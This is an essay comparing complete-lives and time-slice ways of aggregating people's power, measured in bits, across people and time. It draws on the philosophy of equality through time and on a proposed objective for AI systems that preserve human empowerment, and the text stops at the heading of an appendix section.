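# Complete-lives and time-slice aggregation of human power

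## Two ways to add up power across people and time

Complete-lives aggregation and time-slice aggregation are two ways to turn the power of many people at many times into a single number. Complete-lives aggregation first combines each person's power over time, then compares and combines the results across people. Time-slice aggregation first compares and combines people's power at each moment, then combines the results over time. Economists and moral philosophers have long faced the same choice when they add up income or wellbeing. Designers of artificial intelligence now face it too, because some researchers want AI systems to protect or increase human power. Such a system has to compare possible actions, and the two methods can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

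### Power in bits

Power here means a person's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, whatever they actually want. Someone who never wants to leave her village still has more power if the road out is open.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should look after this ability directly. One reason is their worry that automated decision-making may gradually disempower people. The other is the difficulty of learning what people want. In the assistance game, a better-known design, the system learns a person's wants by watching and interacting with them, which presupposes that those wants are definite. Heitzig and Potham point to arguments that human goals keep changing and that nobody can reliably identify them from outside. A system scored on power doesn't need to know people's actual goals, but it does need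 to model how people would act if they had various goals and what would follow. Heitzig and Potham treat the claim that such a system would be both safe and useful as a working hypothesis. They support it with small mathematical examples and leave tests with real people for later.

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log2 k bits of power. A person with only one attainable goal has no choice to make and so has 0 bits. Each doubling of the number of attainable goals adds 1 bit, so 2 goals give 1 bit, 4 goals give 2 bits and 8 goals give 3 bits.

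The logarithm makes independent choices add up. Suppose someone can take any of four jobs and, whatever the job, live in either of two towns. That makes eight combinations, or 3 bits, which is the 2 bits from the jobs plus the 1 bit from the towns. Bits can also be fractional. A goal that a person can attain only with some probability counts as less than a whole goal, so a person may have 2.5 bits, which corresponds to about 5.7 goals.

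### Rows first or columns first

For one person at one moment, the score would be that person's power in bits. But any important AI system affects many people for years, and almost anything it does will raise one person's power now and lower someone else's, or the same person's, later. To choose between actions, it needs to rank patterns of power across people and time, and the simplest way to do that is to give each pattern a number.

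We can picture the pattern as a table with people as rows and times as columns, where each cell holds one person's bits at one time. The philosopher John Broome draws much the same picture for wellbeing in *The value of living longer*, and compares the two procedures to looking at it through a slit. A horizontal slit shows one life from beginning to end, and a vertical slit shows everybody at one moment. Working along the rows first gives the complete-lives order, and working down the columns first gives the time-slice order.

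Here are three policies that an AI system might follow towards two people, A and B, over two periods.

| Policy | Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Turns | A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Turns | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Small gap | A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Small gap | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

All three contain 8 bits in total, so they tie on a simple sum. They differ in how the bits are spread, and how unequal the spread looks depends on whether we compare rows or columns. Across the rows, A and B have the same lifetime total under Equal and Turns, but A has 2 bits more under Small gap. Within each column, A and B differ by 2 bits under Turns (4 over both periods) and by 1 bit under Small gap (2 over both periods).

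To get from gaps to scores, take the 8 bits and subtract half a bit for every bit of gap.

| Policy | Lifetime gap | Gaps summed over the moments | Complete-lives score | Time-slice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Turns | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Small gap | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The complete-lives order ranks Turns above Small gap, and the time-slice order ranks them the other way round. The penalty of one half is arbitrary, but any penalty above zero and below one bit gives the same two rankings, and the score still rises whenever anybody gains power and nobody loses any.

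The two methods reflect a disagreement about whether a later reversal makes up for an earlier inequality. In period 1 of Turns, A can reach eight goals and B only two. Someone who looks at whole lives will answer that B's turn is coming, but someone who looks at each period will object that B is badly outmatched in period 1, and that a later period in which A is outmatched just as badly adds a second objectionable state of affairs. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised the same difficulty with an example of lords and peasants who change places.

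According to Heitzig and Potham, applied economics tends to add across people first when it deals with growth or climate over generations, while moral philosophy more often adds up each life first. In a seminar talk, *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome describes how economists value the country or the world at each date and then add up those values across dates, usually giving later dates less weight.

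### Moving power from the stronger to the weaker

Both scores are inequality-averse because they penalize gaps. A score is inequality-averse if it rises whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their ranks. Economists call this condition the Pigou–Dalton principle, and Heitzig and Potham adopt it as one of their axioms for combining people's power at a single moment.

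In period 1 of Turns, A has 3 bits and B has 1. Moving half a bit from A to B leaves them with 2.5 and 1.5. The total is still 4 bits, but the gap shrinks from 2 bits to 1, so the score for that period rises from 3 to 3.5. Counted in goals, however, A drops from 8 to about 5.7 and B rises from 2 to about 2.8. Together they lose about one and a half goals, so a score that added up goals would fall. Measuring power on a logarithmic scale already gives weight to the person with few options, before any penalty for inequality is applied.

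The condition doesn't specify whose power it applies to, or over what stretch of time. Suppose the half bit moves from A to B in period 1 and nothing changes in period 2. A now has 2.5 bits and then 1, while B has 1.5 and then 3. Because the transfer goes from the stronger person to the weaker one in period 1, the gaps in the two periods now sum to 3 bits instead of 4, and the time-slice score rises from 6 to 6.5. But the lifetime totals, which were equal, are now 3.5 and 4.5, so the complete-lives score drops from 8 to 7.5. Two designers who both insist on inequality aversion could therefore disagree about whether the system should make the transfer.

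### When the order makes no difference

The two approaches give the same total for any score that applies a single function to every cell of the table and adds up the results. The terms of a sum can be added in any order, so it does not matter whether one starts with the rows or the columns.

Such a score can still be inequality-averse, for example if it adds up the square root of the power in each cell. The square root rises more slowly as power grows, so an extra half bit adds more to the score when it goes to somebody with 1 bit than to somebody with 3. The totals over the four cells are about 5.66 for Equal, 5.61 for Small gap and 5.46 for Turns, so Small gap ranks above Turns, as it did in the time-slice order above.

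The problem appears with a fourth policy, which gives A 3 bits and B 1 bit in both periods. This is fixed dominance, meaning that the same person or group is stronger in every period. Its cells contain two 3s and two 1s, as under Turns, so the sum is again 5.46. But the lifetime totals are 4 and 4 under Turns, and 6 and 2 under fixed dominance. No choice of function can distinguish the two policies, because the sum doesn't depend on who has which level of power.

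Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, make the point with longer lives. In their first society, half the people have welfare of 10, 10, 0 and 0 over four stages of life, and the other half have 0, 0, 10 and 10. In the second, half have 10 at every stage and the other half have 0. The first society is perfectly equal in lifetime totals, but the two are equally unequal when compared moment by moment with the additive measures usual in this literature. Galanis and Veneziani call this second result paradoxical.

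Broome gives a milder version with only levels 1 and 2. In one world, some people live at level 1 all their lives and others at level 2. In another, everybody starts at 1 and ends at 2. At any moment, both worlds have one person at each level.

Broome's case also shows that the difficulty is not limited to sums. It arises for any score that first values each moment on its own, as long as swapping people's names at a moment doesn't change that value. For example, the time-slice score with the penalty for gaps is 6 for both Turns and fixed dominance. The complete-lives score distinguishes these two, giving 8 for Turns and 6 for fixed dominance, but it doesn't distinguish Turns from Equal, which also scores 8 even though nobody in it is ever outmatched.

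### Why the sum is hard to avoid

According to a theorem, the only score that can be worked out in either order is a plain sum. The theorem relies on what economists call separability. Times are separable, in Broome's definition, if each moment can be valued independently of what happens at other moments, and if those values together determine the value of the whole. Lives are separable if the same holds for each person's life, independently of other people's. The time-slice order requires separable times, and the complete-lives order requires separable lives.

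Suppose a score satisfies both requirements, more power in any cell always counts as better, and tiny changes in power never make the ranking jump. By the theorem, the score must then rank policies just as a sum with one term for each cell would. *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (Mongin and Pivato, 2015) gives a modern proof, which rests on work by W. M. Gorman (*The Structure of Utility Functions*, 1968) and Gérard Debreu.

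The proof relies on the overlap between rows and columns. A's cell in period 1, for example, belongs both to A's life and to period 1. Gorman showed that when two separable groups overlap in this way, the overlap and the leftover parts are also separable. Applying this result repeatedly across the table shows that every cell, and every collection of cells, is separable from the rest. By Debreu's theorem, the score is then a sum of functions, one for each cell, which may differ from one another. If the score also doesn't depend on names or dates, the function is the same for every cell, and the result is the plain sum, which gives Turns and fixed dominance the same score.

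Gorman and Debreu assumed that any combination of levels in the cells is possible. In *The Separability Theorems*, a chapter of *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome warns that the published proofs depend on this assumption, which may be objectionable in some contexts. Power looks like one of those contexts, because A's control over something often excludes B's. Mongin and Pivato do without the assumption, but they still need each cell to be able to vary a little by itself.

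The scores with a penalty for gaps escape the theorem because each violates one of the two requirements. Under the complete-lives score, period 1 can't be valued without knowing period 2. For example, whether 3 bits for A and 1 for B is a worse start than 2 bits each depends on what follows. If both people will have 2 bits in period 2, the equal start leads to a score of 8 and the unequal start to 7. If A will have 1 bit and B will have 3, the unequal start leads to 8 and the equal start to 7.

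Under the time-slice score, A's life has no value independent of B's. Suppose A can have either 2 bits throughout or 3 bits and then 1. If B has 2 bits throughout, the score is 8 when A's life is steady and 7 when it is uneven. If B has 3 bits and then 1, the score is 7 when A's life is steady and 8 when it is uneven, because A's and B's power then changes together.

Broome would give up separable times, and his main argument is about the length of life. He compares two worlds in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, but in one of them everybody lives twice as long. Every snapshot of the two worlds is the same, so a score built from snapshots must rank them equally, but most people think the longer lives are better. One could keep separable times despite this example, a position Broome calls separatism. He finds it implausible, though he allows that some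 philosophical defence of it might be possible.

Treating lives as separable has its own difficulty, as he acknowledges, because inequality seems to be a relation between people and not a feature of any one life. He answers that if inequality is bad, it is bad for individuals because it is unfair to them, so it already counts in their wellbeing. This answer is hard to apply to a table of bits. Where A's power blocks B's goals, B already has fewer bits, but the remaining gap between 3 bits and 1 bit is still a fact about two rows.

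Broome's later book, *Weighing Lives* (2004), concludes by adding wellbeing across both times and people. According to Cullity's review, a person's lifetime wellbeing is the sum of their wellbeing at each time, and the value of a population is the sum of the amounts by which each life exceeds a neutral level, the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The formula can give weight to longevity because the neutral level applies to a whole life. When the same people exist for the same length of time under every option, the neutral level subtracts the same amount from each option and does not affect the comparison. In that case, applying the formula to bits would give Equal, Turns and Small gap the same value.

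### Caring more about one kind of gap than the other

The plain sum applies the same curve to differences between people and to differences between times. The economists Berger and Emmerling examine what happens when the two curves differ in their working paper *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents* (2017), later published in a journal as *Welfare as Equity Equivalents* (2020). They measure a distribution by its equity equivalent, the level that, if spread evenly, would be as good as the actual distribution. A coefficient sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. When the coefficient is 0, the equity equivalent is the ordinary average, and it falls towards the lowest level in the distribution as the coefficient rises.

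If the aversion coefficient is the same for both dimensions, the order of aggregation provably does not matter and the score reduces to the additive case. Otherwise, the order generally matters. For the family of curves most common in economics, the equity equivalent is higher when aggregation starts with the dimension that has the weaker aversion. The main exception is a table whose rows are all multiples of one another, for which both orders give the same score.

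Their formula also works for bits. With a coefficient of 2 between people and 0 between times, the complete-lives order gives A and B an average of 2 bits each in Turns, and since these are equal, the final figure is 2. In the time-slice order, 3 bits and 1 bit have an equity equivalent of 1.5 in each period, so the final figure is 1.5. Small gap, whose rows are multiples of each other, comes to 1.875 in either order. Turns therefore ranks above Small gap in the complete-lives order and below it in the time-slice order, as before. With a coefficient of 2 in both dimensions, Turns and fixed dominance both come to 1.5 in either order.

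One of Berger and Emmerling's tables has the same structure as Turns, with two equally likely states of the world in place of the two periods. One country consumes 10 units in the first state and 20 in the second, and the other country has the reverse. With an aversion coefficient of 0.7 between countries and 2 between states, combining the countries first gives 14.4, and combining the states first gives 13.3. In a table of this kind, the first step produces two equal numbers, so the aversion assigned to the second step has no effect.

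The comparison also depends on which of the two aversions is stronger. Berger and Emmerling report a survey by Atkinson and colleagues (2009), who typically found the weakest aversion to inequality between people, a stronger aversion to inequality over time, and the strongest aversion to risk. Those answers are about consumption and may not hold for power. If they did, Turns would lose much of its advantage in the complete-lives order, because the unevenness within each life would count against it. The advantage is fragile even when the aversion to inequality between people is stronger. If the coefficient between people stays at 2 and the coefficient within a life rises from 0 to one half, Turns comes to about 1.87 in the complete-lives order, slightly below the 1.875 of Small gap.

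## Lords and peasants who change places

Turns is a small version of a case from Dennis McKerlie's *Equality and Time* (1989), in which the lords and peasants of a feudal society change places. Cass retells the case in *Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023), with two castes that swap every twenty years. Both castes spend the same number of years on top, so comparing whole lives shows no inequality. On any given day, though, the society is as unequal as one whose ranks never change.

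Larry Temkin gives a more personal version in the chapter on equality through time in his book *Inequality* (1993). Kappel (1997) quotes Temkin's description in *Equality, Priority, and Time*. Job1 has health, wealth, the love of everyone who knows him and complete inner peace. Job2 is a disfigured beggar who has lost his loved ones and sleeps in the street. After forty years they trade situations, and their lives as wholes are exactly equal in quality.

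Both cases are about well-being. A lord differs from a peasant in comfort and respect as well as in options, and Job2 suffers terribly. In Turns, the only difference is in options, so an argument that works for the lords or for Job may not work for bits.

### The case for comparing whole lives

On the complete-lives view, equality matters between people's whole lives, not between people at a particular time. Kappel counts John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel among the philosophers who assume it. Nagel states it most plainly in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), in a passage that Galanis and Veneziani quote. He says an egalitarian principle is about "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death", not about who has which rewards at a given time.

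The main argument for the view is that one person's gain can't compensate another person for having less. If B has few options now, giving A more options does nothing to make up for it, but giving B more later might. Under Turns, B gets 1 bit and then 3, so the later gain might make up for the earlier shortage. Under fixed dominance, A has 3 bits and B has 1 in both periods, so B never gets a later gain.

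This is why the same philosophers can be strict about distribution between lives and relaxed about it within a life. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, traces the contrast to Rawls, who thought a person may aim for the largest total within one life but a society may not do the same across separate lives. Nagel accepted the contrast but criticized Rawls's argument for it.

Huemer (2003), in *Non-Egalitarianism*, doesn't think that equality has any value in itself, but he thinks that anyone who does should compare whole lives. If you were about to enter a world like Turns and didn't care whether good things came early or late, you would have no selfish reason to prefer A's place to B's. It is then hard to say who the victim of the inequality is. Picking A or B would be arbitrary, and they can't both be victims, since a complaint about inequality is about how one person fares relative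 to others. A critic might answer that the first half is unfair to B and the second half to A. Huemer replies that this makes the whole unfair only if unfairness adds up over time, and a world like Turns looks like a counterexample to that.

Cass mentions another attraction of the long view. Many theories of justice accept inequalities that result from people's own efforts and choices, and a snapshot doesn't show how an inequality arose. If B has 1 bit today because B spent last year closing off options, the gap may not be unjust.

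The compensation argument assumes that good and bad stretches of one life can be added together. Some philosophers deny this even for well-being. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman argues that adding up the values of a person's moments won't necessarily give the value of the life.

The assumption looks even weaker for power. Cass asks us to score how far a person can live autonomously at a given time, from 0, where even the basic conditions are missing, to 5, where opportunities and resources are extensive. A life that scores 2 in its first half and 3 in its second has the same total as one that scores 5 and then 0. But the person in the second life lives autonomously for only half of it, and Cass doubts that the first half makes up for the second. Similarly, someone with 4 bits and then 0 has the same lifetime total as someone with 2 bits throughout, but goes from sixteen attainable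 goals in the first period to no choice in the second. Under Turns nobody drops below 1 bit, which is still a choice between two goals, so Cass's example counts less against Turns than against more extreme exchanges.

### McKerlie's objection and what it costs

McKerlie thought that the feudal society remains objectionable even if every loss is later compensated. On the simultaneous segments view, which he contrasted with the complete-lives view, inequality between people during the same period matters in itself. Gaps at different times add up and never cancel, as in the time-slice score. A gap in the distant past or future counts as much as one today, provided the two people have their unequal shares at the same time.

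The objection depends heavily on our reaction to the examples. In *Dimensions of Equality*, McKerlie concedes that somebody can value equality for its own sake and still think that the second inequality cancels the first. Huemer reports no intuition that a world like Turns is unequal. He feels some pull from the story of the two Jobs, but suspects that other features of the story cause it. God's treatment of Job2 would be unjust even if Job1 did not exist, and the reader learns of the misery before the reversal. Huemer suggests imagining instead a being who has 300 points of well-being to give out and distributes them as in Turns. He thinks neither recipient could then complain of unfairness.

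McKerlie also gave an example that is awkward for his own view. You and I both have dentist's appointments on Friday, mine at 10:30 and yours at 11:00. If simultaneous inequality is bad, you have a reason to move yours to 10:30 so that we suffer at the same time. Huemer points out that this reason would be as strong as the reason to transfer half of one person's suffering to another, when the same amount of inequality is at stake.

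The advice is less odd when applied to power. Suppose A and B each spend one month at 1 bit and the rest of the year at 3. One of them badly outmatches the other for two months of the year if their bad months fall at different times, and never if they coincide. Making the bad months coincide doesn't give either person more options, but it does mean that neither faces a stronger party.

A harder objection to answer is that the simultaneous segments view can prefer a history in which everyone does worse over life, as Huemer notes, again drawing on McKerlie. The time-slice score from the earlier tables (total bits minus half of every gap) does this. It gives Turns 6, but it gives 6.4 to a policy under which A and B each have 1.6 bits in both periods, because that policy has no gaps. Yet each person's lifetime total is only 3.2 bits under that policy, compared with 4 under Turns. A complete-lives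 defender will say that the system has made both people weaker for nobody's benefit. Someone who takes McKerlie's side has to answer that lifetime totals leave out part of what matters to A and B, or that equality is sometimes worth this loss.

If we reject compensation across time, we may also have to reject it between different kinds of options. O'Brien (2019) argues in *The Unit and Currency of Egalitarian Concern* that the reasons some egalitarians give for looking beyond whole lives are equally reasons for looking beyond overall welfare to its constituents. To apply this to power, suppose A can take any of eight jobs but must stay in one town, while B can live in any of eight towns but has only one possible job. Each has 3 bits. If later options don't make up for a lack of options now, it isn't obvious why a wide choice of towns should make up for having no choice of work.

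### Which part of one life to compare with which part of another

We can also compare parts of lives that are not simultaneous. McKerlie's 1989 paper distinguished simultaneous parts from corresponding segments, and Temkin examined both at length. On the corresponding segments view, we compare childhood with childhood and old age with old age, whenever they occur. McKerlie also listed a comparison of every part of one life with every part of every other life, but later called this implausible.

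Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a further pairing in 2003, which he called ranking-order segments. It matches the best part of one life with the best part of another, the second-best with the second-best, and so on down to the worst. He accepted Temkin's case against the complete-lives view but thought his pairing kept what was attractive in that view.

The table gives the total gap in bits under each comparison, for two people born at the same time. It includes two new policies: "In step", which gives both people 3 bits and then 1, and "One steady", which gives A 3 bits and then 1 while B has 2 throughout.

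| Policy | A's bits | B's bits | Whole lives | Simultaneous or corresponding segments | Ranking-order segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Small gap | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed dominance | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In step | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One steady | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In Turns, comparing simultaneous segments gives a gap of 2 bits in both periods, but comparing ranking-order segments gives no gap, because each person has 3 bits in their best period and 1 in their worst. The ranking-order view differs from the complete-lives view only when the lives have different shapes, as in One steady, where A has 1 bit more than B in their best periods and 1 bit less in their worst.

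So on the ranking-order view, there is nothing wrong with the lords and peasants changing places, as long as both castes have the same mix of good and bad years. Galanis and Veneziani find the view's ethical basis unclear. It has a more specific problem when applied to power, because the pairing ignores whether A is strongest when B is weakest. Turns, where A and B are always unequal, therefore counts the same as In step, where they are always equal.

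Anyone who compares parts of lives has to decide how long a part is. If the two periods of Turns last twenty years each and we compare people over forty-year segments, the gap disappears. If A and B trade places every month and we compare them year by year, we may again find no gap. It is hard to explain why inequalities within a segment should cancel out when inequalities between segments do not. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) writes in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination* that the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure rejects equality between simultaneous segments mainly because any choice of length seems arbitrary. Galanis and Veneziani add that longer segments make the verdicts more stable but less distinctive, until, in the limit, we are comparing whole lives. Someone measuring power could set the length to the time people need to carry out their plans, but a plan may take an afternoon or thirty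 years.

### People born at different times

Comparing simultaneous segments of people's lives can give a different result from comparing corresponding segments when people have different birth dates. Suppose A lives through periods 1 and 2, B lives through periods 2 and 3, and both have 3 bits of power when young and 1 when old. They have the same power at each stage of life, so comparing corresponding segments shows no inequality. But in period 2, the only one they share, A is old with 1 bit and B is young with 3, so comparing simultaneous segments shows a gap of 2 bits.

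The verdicts also reverse if A has 1 bit when young and 3 when old, while B has 3 when young and 1 when old. In period 2 both have 3 bits, so the simultaneous gap is zero. But B has 2 bits more than A in youth and 2 fewer in old age, so the corresponding gaps sum to 4. In both cases each person has a lifetime total of 4 bits, so neither case is objectionable on the complete-lives view.

Galanis and Veneziani defend corresponding segments as a goal, but not as a general measure of inequality. They think earlier writers confused the question of how to measure inequality in an unequal society with the question of what an equal society would look like. On measurement, they do not dispute Temkin's conclusion that several views are plausible in some cases and none is plausible in all. As a goal, they prefer a society in which everybody has the same pattern over life. People who match at every stage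 also match in total, so this goal includes complete-lives equality and rules out lords and peasants changing places.

They object to simultaneous equality as a goal for two reasons. First, shifting somebody's birth date by a few months can change the verdict, even though nobody's life has become any better or worse. Second, simultaneous equality favours building a nuclear plant that will eventually explode. Without the plant, everyone's well-being rises from 1 to 4 over the four stages of life, so the old are always better off than the young. With it, everybody alive at any given time enjoys the same very high level, until the plant explodes in period 10 and leaves everyone afterwards with nothing. Contemporaries are therefore always equal if people build the plant. A score that also counts total power could still reject the plant, even though its measure of inequality would favour building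 it.

McKerlie had suggested requiring equality both between whole lives and between contemporaries. That rules out the plant, because people born late get nothing. Galanis and Veneziani reply with a society in which everybody has the same level in each period, and that level goes through 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then starts again. Contemporaries are always equal, and everyone who lives for four periods gets 10 in total. Galanis and Veneziani see no egalitarian reason to prefer this society to one where everybody moves from 1 to 4 with age. Their own goal also has a drawback, because it permits happy youth and miserable old age as long as every generation goes through both. McKerlie's later example of the Unequal City has that form.

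### Priority for whoever is badly off at a time

Kappel thinks something other than inequality makes the examples persuasive. Job2's illness and grief would be just as terrible if Job1 did not exist. If these cases move us, Kappel argues, we should replace equality with priority rather than add simultaneous equality to the complete-lives view. Priority is the view that a benefit has more moral value the worse off its recipient is. Kappel writes about well-being but expects most of the argument to hold for resources.

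If we apply the view to power, an extra half bit matters more to someone who has few bits. This weight is in addition to the logarithm, which only determines the size of a gain.

The sum of square roots from the previous section expresses priority at a time. Raising B from 1 bit to 1.5 adds about 0.22 to the sum, while raising A from 3 to 3.5 adds about 0.14. B's contribution is the same whatever A has, but under the time-slice score it depends on A. If A has 3 bits, B's extra half bit adds 0.75, because it increases the total and narrows the gap. If A has 1 bit, B's extra half bit adds only 0.25, because it increases the total but creates a gap.

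The two approaches often agree, since both favour dividing a fixed total more evenly. McKerlie proposes a test to separate them, which philosophers call levelling down. If A falls from 3 bits to 1 while B stays at 1, the gap disappears, so someone who values equality at a time must say that things have improved in one respect, even if they are worse overall. On the priority view nothing has improved, since the sum of square roots falls from 2.73 to 2 and neither person's term rises.

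Like Turns, In step contains two 3s and two 1s, so priority at a time gives both policies a score of 5.46. Someone who objects to Turns only because each person spends a period with few options should object equally to In step, so anyone who finds Turns worse must be objecting to the gap between lords and peasants. McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, explains why priority at a time doesn't distinguish the two policies. The view values each part of a life according to how well that part goes, regardless of which parts are simultaneous. It also doesn't favour whoever needs help soonest, so it would let us save medicine for one person's severe pain next year rather than use it for another's milder pain today.

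I think Kappel's diagnosis is persuasive for well-being, because the famous examples contain so much misery, but less persuasive for power. A person with 1 bit of power need not be miserable, and the case of the lords and peasants troubles people partly because the lords are so much more powerful than the peasants at any given time.

Priority at a time, like every plain sum, also fails to distinguish Turns from fixed dominance. McKerlie's remedy is to apply priority to lifetimes as well as to times. Kappel had pointed to cases in which we would help the person suffering most now rather than the one who has suffered most over a lifetime. McKerlie agrees about those cases but asks whom we should save if we can save either a twenty-year-old or a sixty-year-old, but not both. The younger person seems to have a special claim, and if priority explains that claim, it must be priority based on whole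 lives. Kappel accepts that one could combine lifetime equality with priority for the suffering, or with simultaneous equality. His only general objection is that priority alone would be simpler.

McKerlie also describes a way to merge the two kinds of priority into one ranking. We first give extra weight to benefits that people receive when they are badly off, then add up the weighted benefits within each life, and finally give extra weight to lives with a low total. With square roots at both weighting steps, the scores are about 3.36 for Equal, 3.34 for Small gap, 3.31 for Turns and 3.28 for fixed dominance. The merged score ranks fixed dominance last of the four, and it still ranks Small gap above Turns, even though it totals each life before comparing people. However, it gives Turns and In step the same score, because every life in both policies has one period at 3 bits and one at 1.

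### Huemer's three worlds

Huemer uses the dispute to argue that equality of well-being has no value in itself. He compares three worlds that closely resemble Equal, Turns and fixed dominance. In world 1, A and B both have a well-being level of 75 throughout their lives. In world 2, A is at 100 for the first half of life and 50 for the second, while B is at 50 and then 100. In world 3, A is at 100 and B at 50 throughout. Total well-being is the same in all three.

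Huemer's argument starts from neutrality within a life, the assumption that how evenly a person's well-being is spread over time makes no difference to how good their life is. A's life is then as good in world 1 as in world 2, and so is B's. Within each world, A's life is also as good as B's, so Huemer concludes that the two worlds have the same value. Worlds 2 and 3 have identical first halves. In the second half of world 2, A and B only swap places, which should make no difference, and the second half of world 3 repeats its first. All four halves therefore have the same value. If the value of a world is the sum of the values of its halves, worlds 2 and 3 are equally good. It follows that world 1 is no better than world 3, where A is twice as well off as B from birth to death.

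A defender of simultaneous equality can accept neutrality within a life but must reject the claim that worlds 1 and 2 are equally good. That claim also assumes that world 2 is equal between people, which is false when equality is measured moment by moment. A defender of the complete-lives view accepts the claim and must deny that value adds up over time. Priority at a time is incompatible with neutrality within a life, because it ranks a steady life above an uneven one with the same total. The scores show the same pattern.

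| Score | Equal (world 1) | Turns (world 2) | Fixed dominance (world 3) | Step that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-lives | 8 | 8 | 6 | Value adds up over time |
| Time-slice | 8 | 6 | 6 | World 2 is equal between people |
| Square roots | 5.66 | 5.46 | 5.46 | Neutrality within a life |
| Plain total | 8 | 8 | 8 | None |

Huemer suggests that the argument also works for opportunities. He asks us to imagine that A and B use theirs equally well, so that each person's well-being is always proportional to their opportunities. But someone can object to being outmatched regardless of how it affects well-being. They can accept that worlds 1 and 2 are equally good in terms of well-being and still deny that Equal and Turns are equally good in terms of power.

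The claim that the first halves are identical also needs a qualification. Well-being in a given year may depend only on what happens that year, but power is an ability to bring things about, often later. A lord for life can carry out a two-year plan that a lord who will become a peasant next year can't. The two have the same power this year only if we count just the goals they can reach this year.

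Huemer's longest argument is about the complete-lives view, which he considers the more natural position for an egalitarian. He raises B slightly in the second half of world 3, from 50 to 60, and assumes that the world is still worse than world 2. To put this in bits, suppose A had 3 and B had 1 in period 1. For period 2, we can give A 1 bit and B 3, which completes Turns, or give A 3 bits and B 1.2. If we subtract half a bit for every bit of gap between them, Turns scores 8 against 6.3 over both periods, but 3 against 3.3 on period 2 alone. The two ways of judging therefore favor opposite choices from the same options.

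Huemer finds it plausible both that we should choose what makes the world as a whole best and that we should choose what makes the future best. The complete-lives view must reject the second rule. He admits that the view then gives consistent advice, and objects only that the rejected rule was plausible too. I don't think the loss is serious. When we decide whether to repay a loan, we consider who lent what to whom, and nobody thinks that is a mistake. But anyone using the complete-lives score needs a record of period 1 before choosing for period 2. Future-directed egalitarians don't need one, because they compare only what remains of each life, and with these numbers they would leave A in the higher position.

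## An AI objective that can be written in either order

Heitzig and Potham needed a formula, so they had to choose between the two orders. The main text of their August 2026 paper uses the time-slice order, and an appendix gives the complete-lives order as an alternative. Both versions use the same measure of one person's power and the same parameters, so they differ only in the order.

### From one goal to a long-term score

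A goal here is the set of world states in which the person has what they wanted. The calculation takes five steps.

| Symbol | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C | How well one person can attain one goal | 1 if the goal holds now; otherwise γ_h times the expected C at the next step, or 0 if there is no next step |
| I | One person's power at one moment | log2 of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals |
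| P | Everybody's power at one moment | −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people |
| T | Everybody's power over one possible future | −log2 of the sum of γ_r^k × 2^(−ηP) over all moments, where k counts steps from now |
| L | The long-term score | −log2 of the expected value of 2^(−ρT) over all possible futures |

C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If someone is sure to attain a goal in n steps, C is γ_h^n. The discount factor γ_h is below 1 because, according to Heitzig and Potham, goals can become irrelevant over time. C also depends on what everybody else does, including the AI system, so a person's power today reflects how the system will behave later.

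The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, four goals that a person can each attain with probability one half add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits, while two goals that the person can attain for sure add up to 2, or 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is the natural value. Someone who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log2 k bits, and with ζ = 2 someone who faces the same k outcomes purely at random has −log2 k bits.

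Here, a person's shortage means 2^(−I), which is one divided by the effective number of goals they can attain. Someone with two goals has a shortage of 1/2, someone with eight has 1/8, and someone with no choice has 1. P is the negative logarithm of the sum of everyone's shortages, each first raised to the power ξ (xi), so P rises as shortages shrink. The larger ξ is, the more P depends on whoever has the fewest options.

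This form follows mainly from three of the axioms. One is that a person who has the same power under two options shouldn't affect which option ranks higher, which leads to a sum over people. Another is that making every goal equally harder to attain shouldn't change the ranking, which leaves only a few families of curves. The third, inequality aversion, selects the family with a negative exponent. Shortages can't fall below zero, so no gain to the powerful can be worth more than a fixed amount. Taking away one person's last choice between two goals outweighs any gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit if ξ = 1, and any gains to three such people if ξ = 2.

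T treats moments much as P treats people. The parameter η (eta) sets the aversion to inequality between times, and γ_r sets how much less later moments count. L handles uncertainty in the same way, with a parameter ρ (rho). When ρ = 1, the system can calculate the score recursively, from the present moment and the expected score at the next one.

The system chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and a parameter β_r controls how much more likely. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and always taking the highest-scoring action could push those aspects into undesirable states.

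### Anonymity and momentism

The main version must use the time-slice order because of two axioms. Under anonymity, P depends only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. Under "momentism", T depends only on the sequence of values of P. Heitzig and Potham put that name in quotation marks and include the axiom in a list of axioms about time that they describe as mostly standard.

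Together, the two axioms imply that Turns and fixed dominance at 3 and 1 bits tie, as they do under the simpler time-slice scores. Swapping A and B in the second period converts one policy into the other and leaves P and T unchanged. The tie holds for every choice of ξ, η, ρ and discount factor, as long as the bits in the table stay the same.

This problem comes from applying anonymity separately at each moment and then discarding everything except P. Anonymity alone wouldn't cause it, because a score can treat people alike by staying the same when A's and B's whole lives are swapped. The complete-lives formula does this if it discounts everyone's future at the same rate.

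### The version in the appendix

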